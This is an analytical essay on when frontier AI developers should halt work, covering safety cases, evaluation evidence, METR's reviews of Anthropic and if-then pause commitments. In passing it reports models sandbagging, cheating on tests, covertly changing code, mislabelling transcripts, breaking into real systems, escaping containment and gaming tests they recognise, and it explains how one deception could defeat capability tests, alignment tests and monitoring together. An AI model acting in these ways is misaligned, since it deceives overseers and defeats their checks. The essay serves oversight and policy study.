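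SB 27 could slow useful research along with dangerous research. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about SB 27's fractional compute caps. Mowshowitz shares some of this concern. He writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state might carry it out badly or too aggressively. He endorses it now because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Someone who expects slower progress could accept his other arguments and still prefer AB 1 alone.

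Several laboratory employees support the bills more firmly. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backs both, based on what he has heard about them, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them. They were speaking for themselves, not for their employers. In a white paper, Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, government evaluation of advanced models and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research.

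California's new legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Legislators can still amend the bills, and Mowshowitz's support for AB 1 assumes they will fix its technical problems.

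## What evidence of alignment would let development continue?

A developer that wants to avoid or end a halt needs evidence that its model is safe enough. How much evidence it needs depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule can either let work continue unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or stop work unless someone shows that it is safe.

### Two burdens of proof

A rule that makes developers stop only if danger is proven and a rule that makes them prove safety first lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When tests are inconclusive, the first rule lets developers continue, while the second makes them wait for better evidence.

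The rule also changes a company's incentive to test. If only proof of danger can stop a model, more thorough testing can lose the company money but never make it any. A company that has to prove safety needs thorough testing to get its product to market.

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for acting before harm occurs. Some harms could be irreversible, dangerous abilities may appear before safeguards exist, and a model might conceal what it can do. These reasons favour requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. But nobody can prove a general-purpose model harmless in every use, so a strict requirement would amount to a moratorium. A workable requirement has to define what counts as safe enough for a given activity.

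METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice, spreads testing over a model's life. The developer runs light tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more staff access to it. METR says it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

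Existing texts differ on who bears the burden of proof. NIST leaves this open during training, while the EU's code puts the burden on the developer. Anthropic has moved the other way, according to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He objects to the company's weaker promise to pause and says a draft bill it shared with Congress seems to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model, which would put the burden on the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the policy change as necessary for flexibility and accepts that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

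### Four kinds of evidence

Capability tests measure whether a model can do the harm. In an example from METR's template, a model reaches the risk tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A model that falls well short probably can't run a damaging attack by itself. That inference fails if the testers used poor prompts or tools, or if the model deliberately did worse than it could. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's written reasoning (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading.

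Safeguard tests check whether something would prevent harm from a model that is assumed to be capable of causing it. Experts try to get past a model's filters with prompts, or a developer instructs a model to break out of its sandbox. A good result can go out of date without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that one of its filters had had a gap for eleven months, and it retrospectively lowered its confidence about chemical and biological misuse (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

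In an alignment test, researchers give a model an opportunity or a motive to misbehave and watch whether it tries to cause harm. In simulations of this sort, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found frontier models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes. Failures like these are good evidence of a problem, at least in similar situations, but a pass is weaker evidence of alignment because it covers only the situations the researchers thought of.

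Monitoring examines what a model does in actual use, so nobody has to invent the right scenario, but it works only if the search covers the right records. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. That incident dated from January, so the absence of an alarm over the following seven months was little evidence of alignment. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out and found no further incidents of similar severity.

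### How a safety case combines them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on. Capability tests support the inability argument, which is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Safeguard tests and monitoring support the control argument, which is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability. Alignment tests support the alignment argument, which is that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

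Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which is close to a safety case, as practice for obligations Anthropic might later face under its own policy. The report concluded that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

The company's next steps were more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its argument about misalignment from eight claims:

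- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities that testers have not seen.
- Misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, so that it affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
- Unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should do little harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
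- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
- Anthropic has considered the right threats.
- The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Some of these claims back each other up. If a model turned out to be misaligned despite the third claim, the safeguards in the sixth might still contain it. The claim about threats has no such backup, because a path to catastrophe that nobody considered could remain open even if all the other claims were true.

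The safety arguments can also fail together. A capable, deceptive model might deliberately underperform on capability tests, behave well in alignment tests and avoid actions that monitoring would flag. If three arguments each seem 90% reliable, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.1% if the failures were independent, but could be close to 10% if the same deception defeats all three.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its policy of November 2026. The policy requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. But a model can get out before either review, as one did in September, so the research stage needs its own argument for safety.

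### Why weak capability stops working as an argument

Inability is the easiest of the three arguments to check. If a model can't plan a project lasting several weeks, it can't carry out a sabotage plan that takes that long, whatever its goals. The argument no longer holds once a model can plan projects of that length.

Testers already find it hard to determine the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success.

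METR's (2026) evaluation of the next version, Mythos 5.1, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. As tests become too easy for new models, outside evaluators depend more on what the developer tells them.

Thresholds become harder to apply too. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress can make a model "highly capable", the category to which the company's commitments to delay apply. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it described its central estimate as just below two and more likely too high than too low,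 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A policy that waits for the best estimate to reach 2 will react late about half the time, even if the estimates are unbiased. A policy that acts at a lower estimate, such as 1.7, will react late less often but raise more false alarms.

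Once a developer can no longer show that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, it has to show that the model is controlled or aligned, and the methods for doing so are less mature. Stelling and colleagues found that company policies were "vastly underdeveloped" on measures against loss of control, and that most described open research directions instead of actual measures.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

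Behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way in a test as it does outside it. That assumption can fail if the model recognises the test, much as drivers slow down for speed cameras. Frontier models have become better at telling tests from real use, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model may pass an alignment test because it recognizes the test rather than because it is aligned, and training can make this more likely. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

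A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that its cybersecurity exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to real systems. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that makes this mistake can do damage it might have avoided had it understood the stakes, so teaching models to behave well only when they think the situation is real would not be enough.

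A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it suspects a test, but the model may not write down everything that influences it. Other remedies include building tests from records of real work, keeping some tests out of training, and examining the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a situation as artificial. Each makes passing a test stronger evidence of alignment, though not conclusive evidence.

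### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A developer believes there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. It has a test that misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 10,000 such models took the test, the results would be:

| | Pass | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Safe | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| All models | 8,600 | 1,400 | 10,000 |

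Of the 8,600 models that pass, 50 are dangerous. A pass therefore reduces the chance of danger from 5% to about 0.6%. If the developer's risk tolerance is 0.1%, a model that passes is still about six times too risky, and work must stop. For this test alone to meet the tolerance, its miss rate would have to fall below about 1.7%, so that no more than eight of the 500 dangerous models got through.

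Given the same table, a developer that stops only for proven danger would continue, since nothing has shown the model to be dangerous. It might continue even if the model were flagged, because only 450 of the 1,400 flagged models, about 32%, are dangerous.

A second test with the same error rates would make it much less likely that a passing model is dangerous, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. Five dangerous models and 7,695 safe ones would pass both, so the chance of danger would be about 0.06%, which is within the tolerance. But if the 50 dangerous models passed the first test because they detected that it was a test, and they detect the second one too, all 50 will pass again. The chance of danger would then stay at about 0.6%, and ten more tests of the same kind would not lower it.

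To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1.7%, the developer would have to run the test on roughly 175 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. Researchers can deliberately train models to be misaligned, and Anthropic's report uses the company's experience with adversarially designed training as part of its evidence. But models made dangerous on purpose may be easier to catch than ones that became dangerous by accident.

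The 5% starting point is a judgement, and it matters just as much. Starting from 1% would give about 0.11% after one pass, and starting from 20% would give 2.7%.

### Where does the tolerance come from?

The example takes the 0.1% as given. Stelling and colleagues follow a method that Campos and others proposed in 2025. A developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then models how the harm could happen and works out which levels of danger and safeguards correspond to that risk. It uses those levels to decide whether to pause.

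A company that sets only a capability threshold has still accepted some level of risk, but nobody outside can see what that level is or notice if it rises. Starting from the risk avoids this problem, because the company writes down how much risk it will tolerate and outsiders can see if it later weakens that limit.

Airlines and nuclear operators can base their risk estimates partly on long records of flights, component failures and near misses. Frontier developers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so their estimates will depend heavily on expert opinion, and a risk limit of 0.1% can look more exact than the estimates compared with it. A framework could use the limit to choose capability thresholds and safeguards, with a margin for error, and then base any decision to halt work on those measurable conditions.

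### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". The rating was "very low" in February, and the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

METR published an outside check of this rating on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not test the models or search the company's records for this review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

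The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That conclusion is short-lived because the next model will not have the same limitations, even if the company carries good safeguards over to it. Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased successor, Model 2, which the company considered a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks.

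Jurkovic and colleagues were much harsher about the quality of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. In the worked example, this concern is about the miss rate. If dangerous models passed as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the original 5% unchanged.

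After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this.

Whether the review supports a halt depends on the burden of proof. A rule that requires proof of danger would let Anthropic continue, because both the company and its reviewers thought the risk was probably low. If Anthropic had to show with confidence that its models were aligned, or that its safeguards would hold against misaligned models, the review suggests it had not done so.

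### Who checks the evidence?

Evidence counts as alignment assurance only if people outside the company can check it. Few companies have strong checks even internally. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve published safety frameworks a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

Anthropic has gone further than most in giving outsiders access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, workspace, and access to internal tools and systems close to that of its own risk assessment team. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis.

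A developer can still withhold the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had good reason to want to see it.

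Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Its October review shows that it is willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor works for an institution that can restrict the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act.

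Publishing can have some effect. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on automated research, it expected the company to revise its public text to reflect the changes anticipated in the updated review.

The timing of checks also matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run in early 2026, of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. After the pilot, METR judged that periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. Staff may have been using a model for months before it goes on sale.

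Professional auditors could do some of this checking. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Cotra thinks the science does not yet support the auditing people are discussing, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against accepted rules, AI auditors would have to invent many of their rules. Cotra argues that companies should make their evidence about risk transparent so that researchers can develop standards. If she is right, heavy redaction slows the work needed to make audits meaningful.

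### What would justify a restart?

The evidence for a restart should match the reason for the halt. If a model escaped through a faulty filter, the developer needs to show that the repaired containment holds, as OpenAI tried to do in October. If the developer stopped because the model had become capable of something dangerous, it needs a control or alignment argument. More capability tests will not help in that case, since the model won't lose the ability.

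A halt over misalignment is the hardest to end. The developer would need to find out why the model behaved as it did, change the training that caused it, and show that the new version behaves well in tests that played no part in the retraining. Without fresh tests, a pass can be misleading. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting a dangerous model and retesting it, and each attempt has a separate 10% chance of a false pass. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 65%. Reporting only the final pass would be accurate but misleading, so evaluators need to know how many attempts failed.

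Work can also restart in stages. After small training runs like those OpenAI continued in August, a cautious developer might let a few employees use the model without internet access, then add tools and users as monitoring results came in. At each stage, the developer would need to specify in advance what behaviour would make it return to an earlier stage, and someone with no stake in the launch date would have to judge whether that behaviour had occurred.

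## Should developers promise in advance to halt?

Evidence about a model's danger is often ambiguous, and a company interpreting it just before a launch has a strong incentive to read it favourably. Supporters of conditional halt commitments therefore want developers to decide in advance what would make them stop. Some critics think developers have already seen enough to stop, while others think almost any halt would do more harm than good.

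### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. The promise takes effect if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot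 do both should not release the model or even keep it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve such promises.

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect a dangerous model next year get safeguards in time, while those who think it will never exist expect the rule to require little more than the tests.

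In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), made a similar case to campaigners for a general pause. He argued that anyone who wants a temporary pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so campaigners could ask developers to write that condition into their policies. Developers would stop building more powerful models when tests showed a dangerous ability, and resume once they met set safety targets. Hubinger also thought companies and governments would agree to this more readily, because they would be giving up possible future gains rather than present ones.

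Developers may find it easy to promise a halt in advance because the gains they would give up are still in the future and some expect never to have to stop. When the promise takes effect, those gains are immediate and those who expected never to halt must do so, which may make the promise hard to keep.

### Thresholds that are vague and self-imposed

Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, responded to the enthusiasm for scaling policies that same month in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He compared them with nuclear safety, where the US regulator requires reactor designs to limit expected core damage to less than once every 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy instead called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could survive on its own outside the company. Campos pointed out that it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.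 Without a number, nobody can tell after an accident whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky.

Campos found the same problem in a threshold suggested by the group that became METR. The threshold was a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree develop a biological weapon about as well as specialists. He asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of them could. A developer cannot answer that without deciding how much risk it will tolerate. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an AI policy think tank's critique of Anthropic's policy, also puts verifiable risk thresholds among its top recommendations.

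Companies were slow to fill the gaps. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's first policy an "IOU on the most important questions". Two years after that policy came out, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that Anthropic had still not specified which capabilities would put a model at its fourth safety level, although the company expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response.

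Hubinger wrote that researchers could test what a model was able to do, but not yet whether it would try to do harm. So he wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their policies for models that might be capable of taking over, and to fill it when better methods existed. Karnofsky similarly described the early commitments as experiments, and expected many of the tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two.

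This is a fair defence of imprecise tests, but not of failing to set a risk tolerance. In 2023, a company could have stated the highest yearly chance of a mass-casualty disaster it would accept, while admitting that it could not yet measure its models against that limit. The fact that the science is young is also no reason for the company to choose the limit itself. Campos objected that a company should not be the one to decide whether to increase catastrophic risks for everyone else.

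Moving the decision to a government would solve that problem, but the measurement would still be difficult. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects disputed judgement calls whenever officials block a model, because the science of risk assessment is weak. He would still give officials the power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh their own profits against the public's risk. To slow development now, however, he prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules that apply only once a model reaches a threshold.

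### Warnings that come too late

A promise to halt doesn't help if the developer fails to notice that the conditions for halting have been met. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that danger can arise during training, before any test scheduled for release. Company policies in 2025 called for tests each time effective computing power, which also accounts for better training methods, grew by a set multiple: two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind. Under Google DeepMind's policy, a model's effective computing power could grow almost sixfold between tests. If an important ability appeared suddenly during that growth, the developer would learn of it only at the next test.

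The usual remedy is a safety margin. Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible government-run AI project, recommends two thresholds. Staff would have to report an ability that reached the lower one, well before it reached the higher one, which would halt work. She would also require reports at regular intervals and after each set increase in computing power, so that a single failed test would not leave managers uninformed.

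A margin helps only if the tests measure roughly the right thing. Hubinger thought that careful engineering, including extra training to bring out a model's abilities, could make capability tests reliable. A critic in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* replied that the testers' methods would have to be as good as anything users invented later. That would be hard, because users have years to experiment and a tester may have only weeks.

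A promise to halt may also make a company reluctant to find that its models have dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked such abilities. Under the old policy, finding that they had them could have forced the company to pause alone, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He does not think the staff made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

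His solution was to remove the automatic consequence, so that staff could describe the risk honestly. Another is to keep the consequence and have an outside tester measure the risk. A tester who loses nothing when a model fails has less reason to overlook problems, though the tester still depends on the company for access. Anthropic's new policy also moves towards outside review, but requires it only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky says the company hopes to make such reviews regular well before models reach that level.

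### Promises that companies rewrite

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its broad promise to pause confirmed a suspicion that critics had held since 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to a discussion of the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In the essay, Mowshowitz writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

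Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies that scaling policies were never mainly meant to bring about a voluntary pause. They were meant to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to spread agreement about the risks. As evidence for the first aim, he notes that Anthropic's models became much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he believes would not have happened without something like the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

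The higher safety levels had the opposite effect. They seemed to require protection against hackers working for states. Karnofsky thought the company could achieve this in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by slowing down almost as much. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon. He compares the two kinds of goal to running, where he goes faster when he is trying to beat his own record than when he is trying to beat the world record.

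So his own account supports using if-then promises to get achievable safeguards built, but gives little reason to rely on them for a halt. He also wrote that he did not expect such a policy to make any frontier company pause alone for a significant time. OpenAI's brief slowdown of Astra that August comes closest to being a counterexample.

Some promises to halt include exceptions. METR's 2023 template let a developer continue with a dangerous model if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. The company would have to be open about this with its board, its staff and the authorities. Campos called this the "white knight clause". He accepted that some companies are safer than others, but doubted that any company would see itself as the careless one, which would make the clause available to all of them.

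Hubinger's plan depended on governments later passing laws to make companies' promises binding. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, also wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. Campos worried that voluntary policies would hinder regulation, because policymakers might mistake a weak policy for an adequate one. A commenter on his essay predicted instead that enacting a modest rule early would make it easier to pass stronger ones later.

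Three years on, both predictions look partly right. California and the EU have built on the companies' practices, as supporters hoped. But California's SB 53 enforces only what a company chooses to write. Karnofsky himself says that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions, and that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. At the start of 2025, a commenter looking back on Hubinger's essay thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about ones that governments enforce.

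### Dangers that nobody listed

An if-then promise has to specify the conditions that trigger it. In the twelve company policies that METR compared, these conditions most often concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some policies covered models that copy themselves, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers.

Campos argued that a company cannot claim to manage risk without first searching for it systematically. He pointed to Chernobyl, where the engineers had not believed the accident was possible. One of Hubinger's critics went further and wanted strong evidence that no unforeseen problem could cause a catastrophe. The critic said that a company unable to estimate that risk should pause until it could.

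Karnofsky replies that the same safeguard often works against several dangers. Strong protection of a model's weights, for example, helps whether a thief wants to make weapons, attack computers or do something nobody has thought of. Hubinger also replied to this objection. He expected dangerous abilities to develop together, so that a test for one would give warning of others. He also hoped that researchers would learn to understand a model's inner workings well enough to notice a problem they had not been looking for. If they could not, companies would be stuck at that stage and would have to move people from building larger models to studying existing ones.

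OpenAI's September pause gave the critics some support, because the company's halt clause did not cover what had gone wrong. A company can still halt when its list has a gap, but it is also free to continue, which promising in advance is meant to prevent. A drafter could add a general clause requiring a halt after any serious behaviour that the developer cannot explain. This would cover more dangers, but it would again be vague.

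Karnofsky concedes that if-then promises do not suit some risks. If harm builds up through many small incidents, there may be no single moment to stop, and it may be better to watch for the trend and respond to it.

### Should work stop now?

Some people argue that developers should pause now instead of promising to pause later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what conditions for pausing a cautious person would have set in 2020. One likely condition was a model behaving deceptively or pretending to be aligned. Models have since done both, at least in tests, and nobody knows which safeguards would be sufficient, so the essay concludes that companies should pause.

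This is a good test of whether thresholds move as companies approach them, but it is weaker evidence of danger, because people in 2020 may have chosen the wrong thresholds. Researchers have since learned that a model can deceive its testers in a contrived experiment without being able to cause a catastrophe. A company that says an old threshold was wrong should be able to name the new evidence that changed its mind, because otherwise it could use the same excuse for every threshold.

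Public calls for a general stop began in March 2023, when an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hubinger complained that nobody was willing to defend six months, because the letter's supporters could not say what should happen afterwards. A commenter who was "very much willing" to defend it argued that if each tenfold increase in computing power carries a 1% chance of human extinction, each increase kills 80 million living people on average, none of whom agreed to the risk.

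The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. MIRI's researchers proposed an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. These proposals have restart conditions, so they are closer to Hubinger's than they first appear. The main difference is that he would let work continue until a test showed danger, while these proposals would halt it until there was evidence of safety.

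ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group, combines a licensing system with bans. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and a data centre would need one to run at more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre just below that limit would take about three years to finish a training run of 10^25 operations, so the two rules complement each other. A safety board could order any model to be shut down.

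ControlAI would also prohibit superintelligent systems and any model without a safety case. Its ban on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems would have a much more immediate effect. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Read literally, the ban would stop this ordinary work as well as the runaway self-improvement that worries ControlAI.

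Calls to stop increased in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier AI. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown that he thinks must last many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's first proposal to slow down seemed to him like braking to 50 km/h, but he revised that to 85 km/h after seeing the details.

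Lifland's forecasting group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Amodei has also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. The group estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates are uncertain, but they illustrate how little a pause achieves if it stops only one activity.

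### The case against halting

The benefits of AI are the most direct argument against stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A halt that delayed such cures would also harm people, though nobody could identify them.

A rough calculation can compare the deaths a halt would cause with those it would prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If medical advances from AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, a one-year halt would lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the halt would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. The one-half share is invented, and a smaller share would lower the 0.4-point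 threshold in proportion.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) reverses the title of a book by MIRI's leaders to say "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and thinks a pause might never end. The essay argues that recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, which depends on market sentiment, and that a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress.

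If this is right, it is a strong argument against a long moratorium but a much weaker one against stopping a single model. The halts of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and the companies involved then resumed training and releasing models.

Opponents also consider the evidence of catastrophe too weak to justify halting. Even Karnofsky did not think in February 2026 that existing systems posed a high catastrophic risk. He feared that a company that stopped alone on ambiguous evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by September leading AI executives disagreed openly, and some resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

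Campos had answered the argument from weak evidence three years earlier with a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman about the Challenger space shuttle. Parts of the shuttle had worn in ways its designers did not expect, but earlier flights had survived. Feynman said the fact that this wear had not led to a catastrophe before was "no guarantee that it will not the next time", unless engineers fully understood the fault. The comparison applies well to a model whose misbehaviour nobody can explain, but less well once a developer has found and fixed the cause.

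A third objection is that enforcing a halt would give the government too much power. On the same panel as Hendrycks, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". ControlAI's plan would require data centres to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. That is much less than watching everyone, as long as dangerous training needs a large data centre. If better methods made it possible on a few machines, the government would have to either monitor far more machines or accept that some training would escape the ban. Whoever could order a halt might also use that power against opponents, a danger that the June directive made plausible. A company's own promise to stop carries neither risk, because it requires no policing of anyone else.

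The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Senator Sanders's call to stop immediately by asking, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel argued that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely. Hubinger's demand for a restart condition is one answer to his question. Another is to use the pause for alignment research, although researchers would be limited to existing models and could learn little about how more powerful ones behave.

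### Facts, values and changes of mind

Much of this debate concerns facts that nobody knows yet. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of being able to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" without a stop. If they agreed on how long alignment would take, they would probably agree on much more. Other unknowns include whether investment would recover after a pause and how small a data centre could train a dangerous model.

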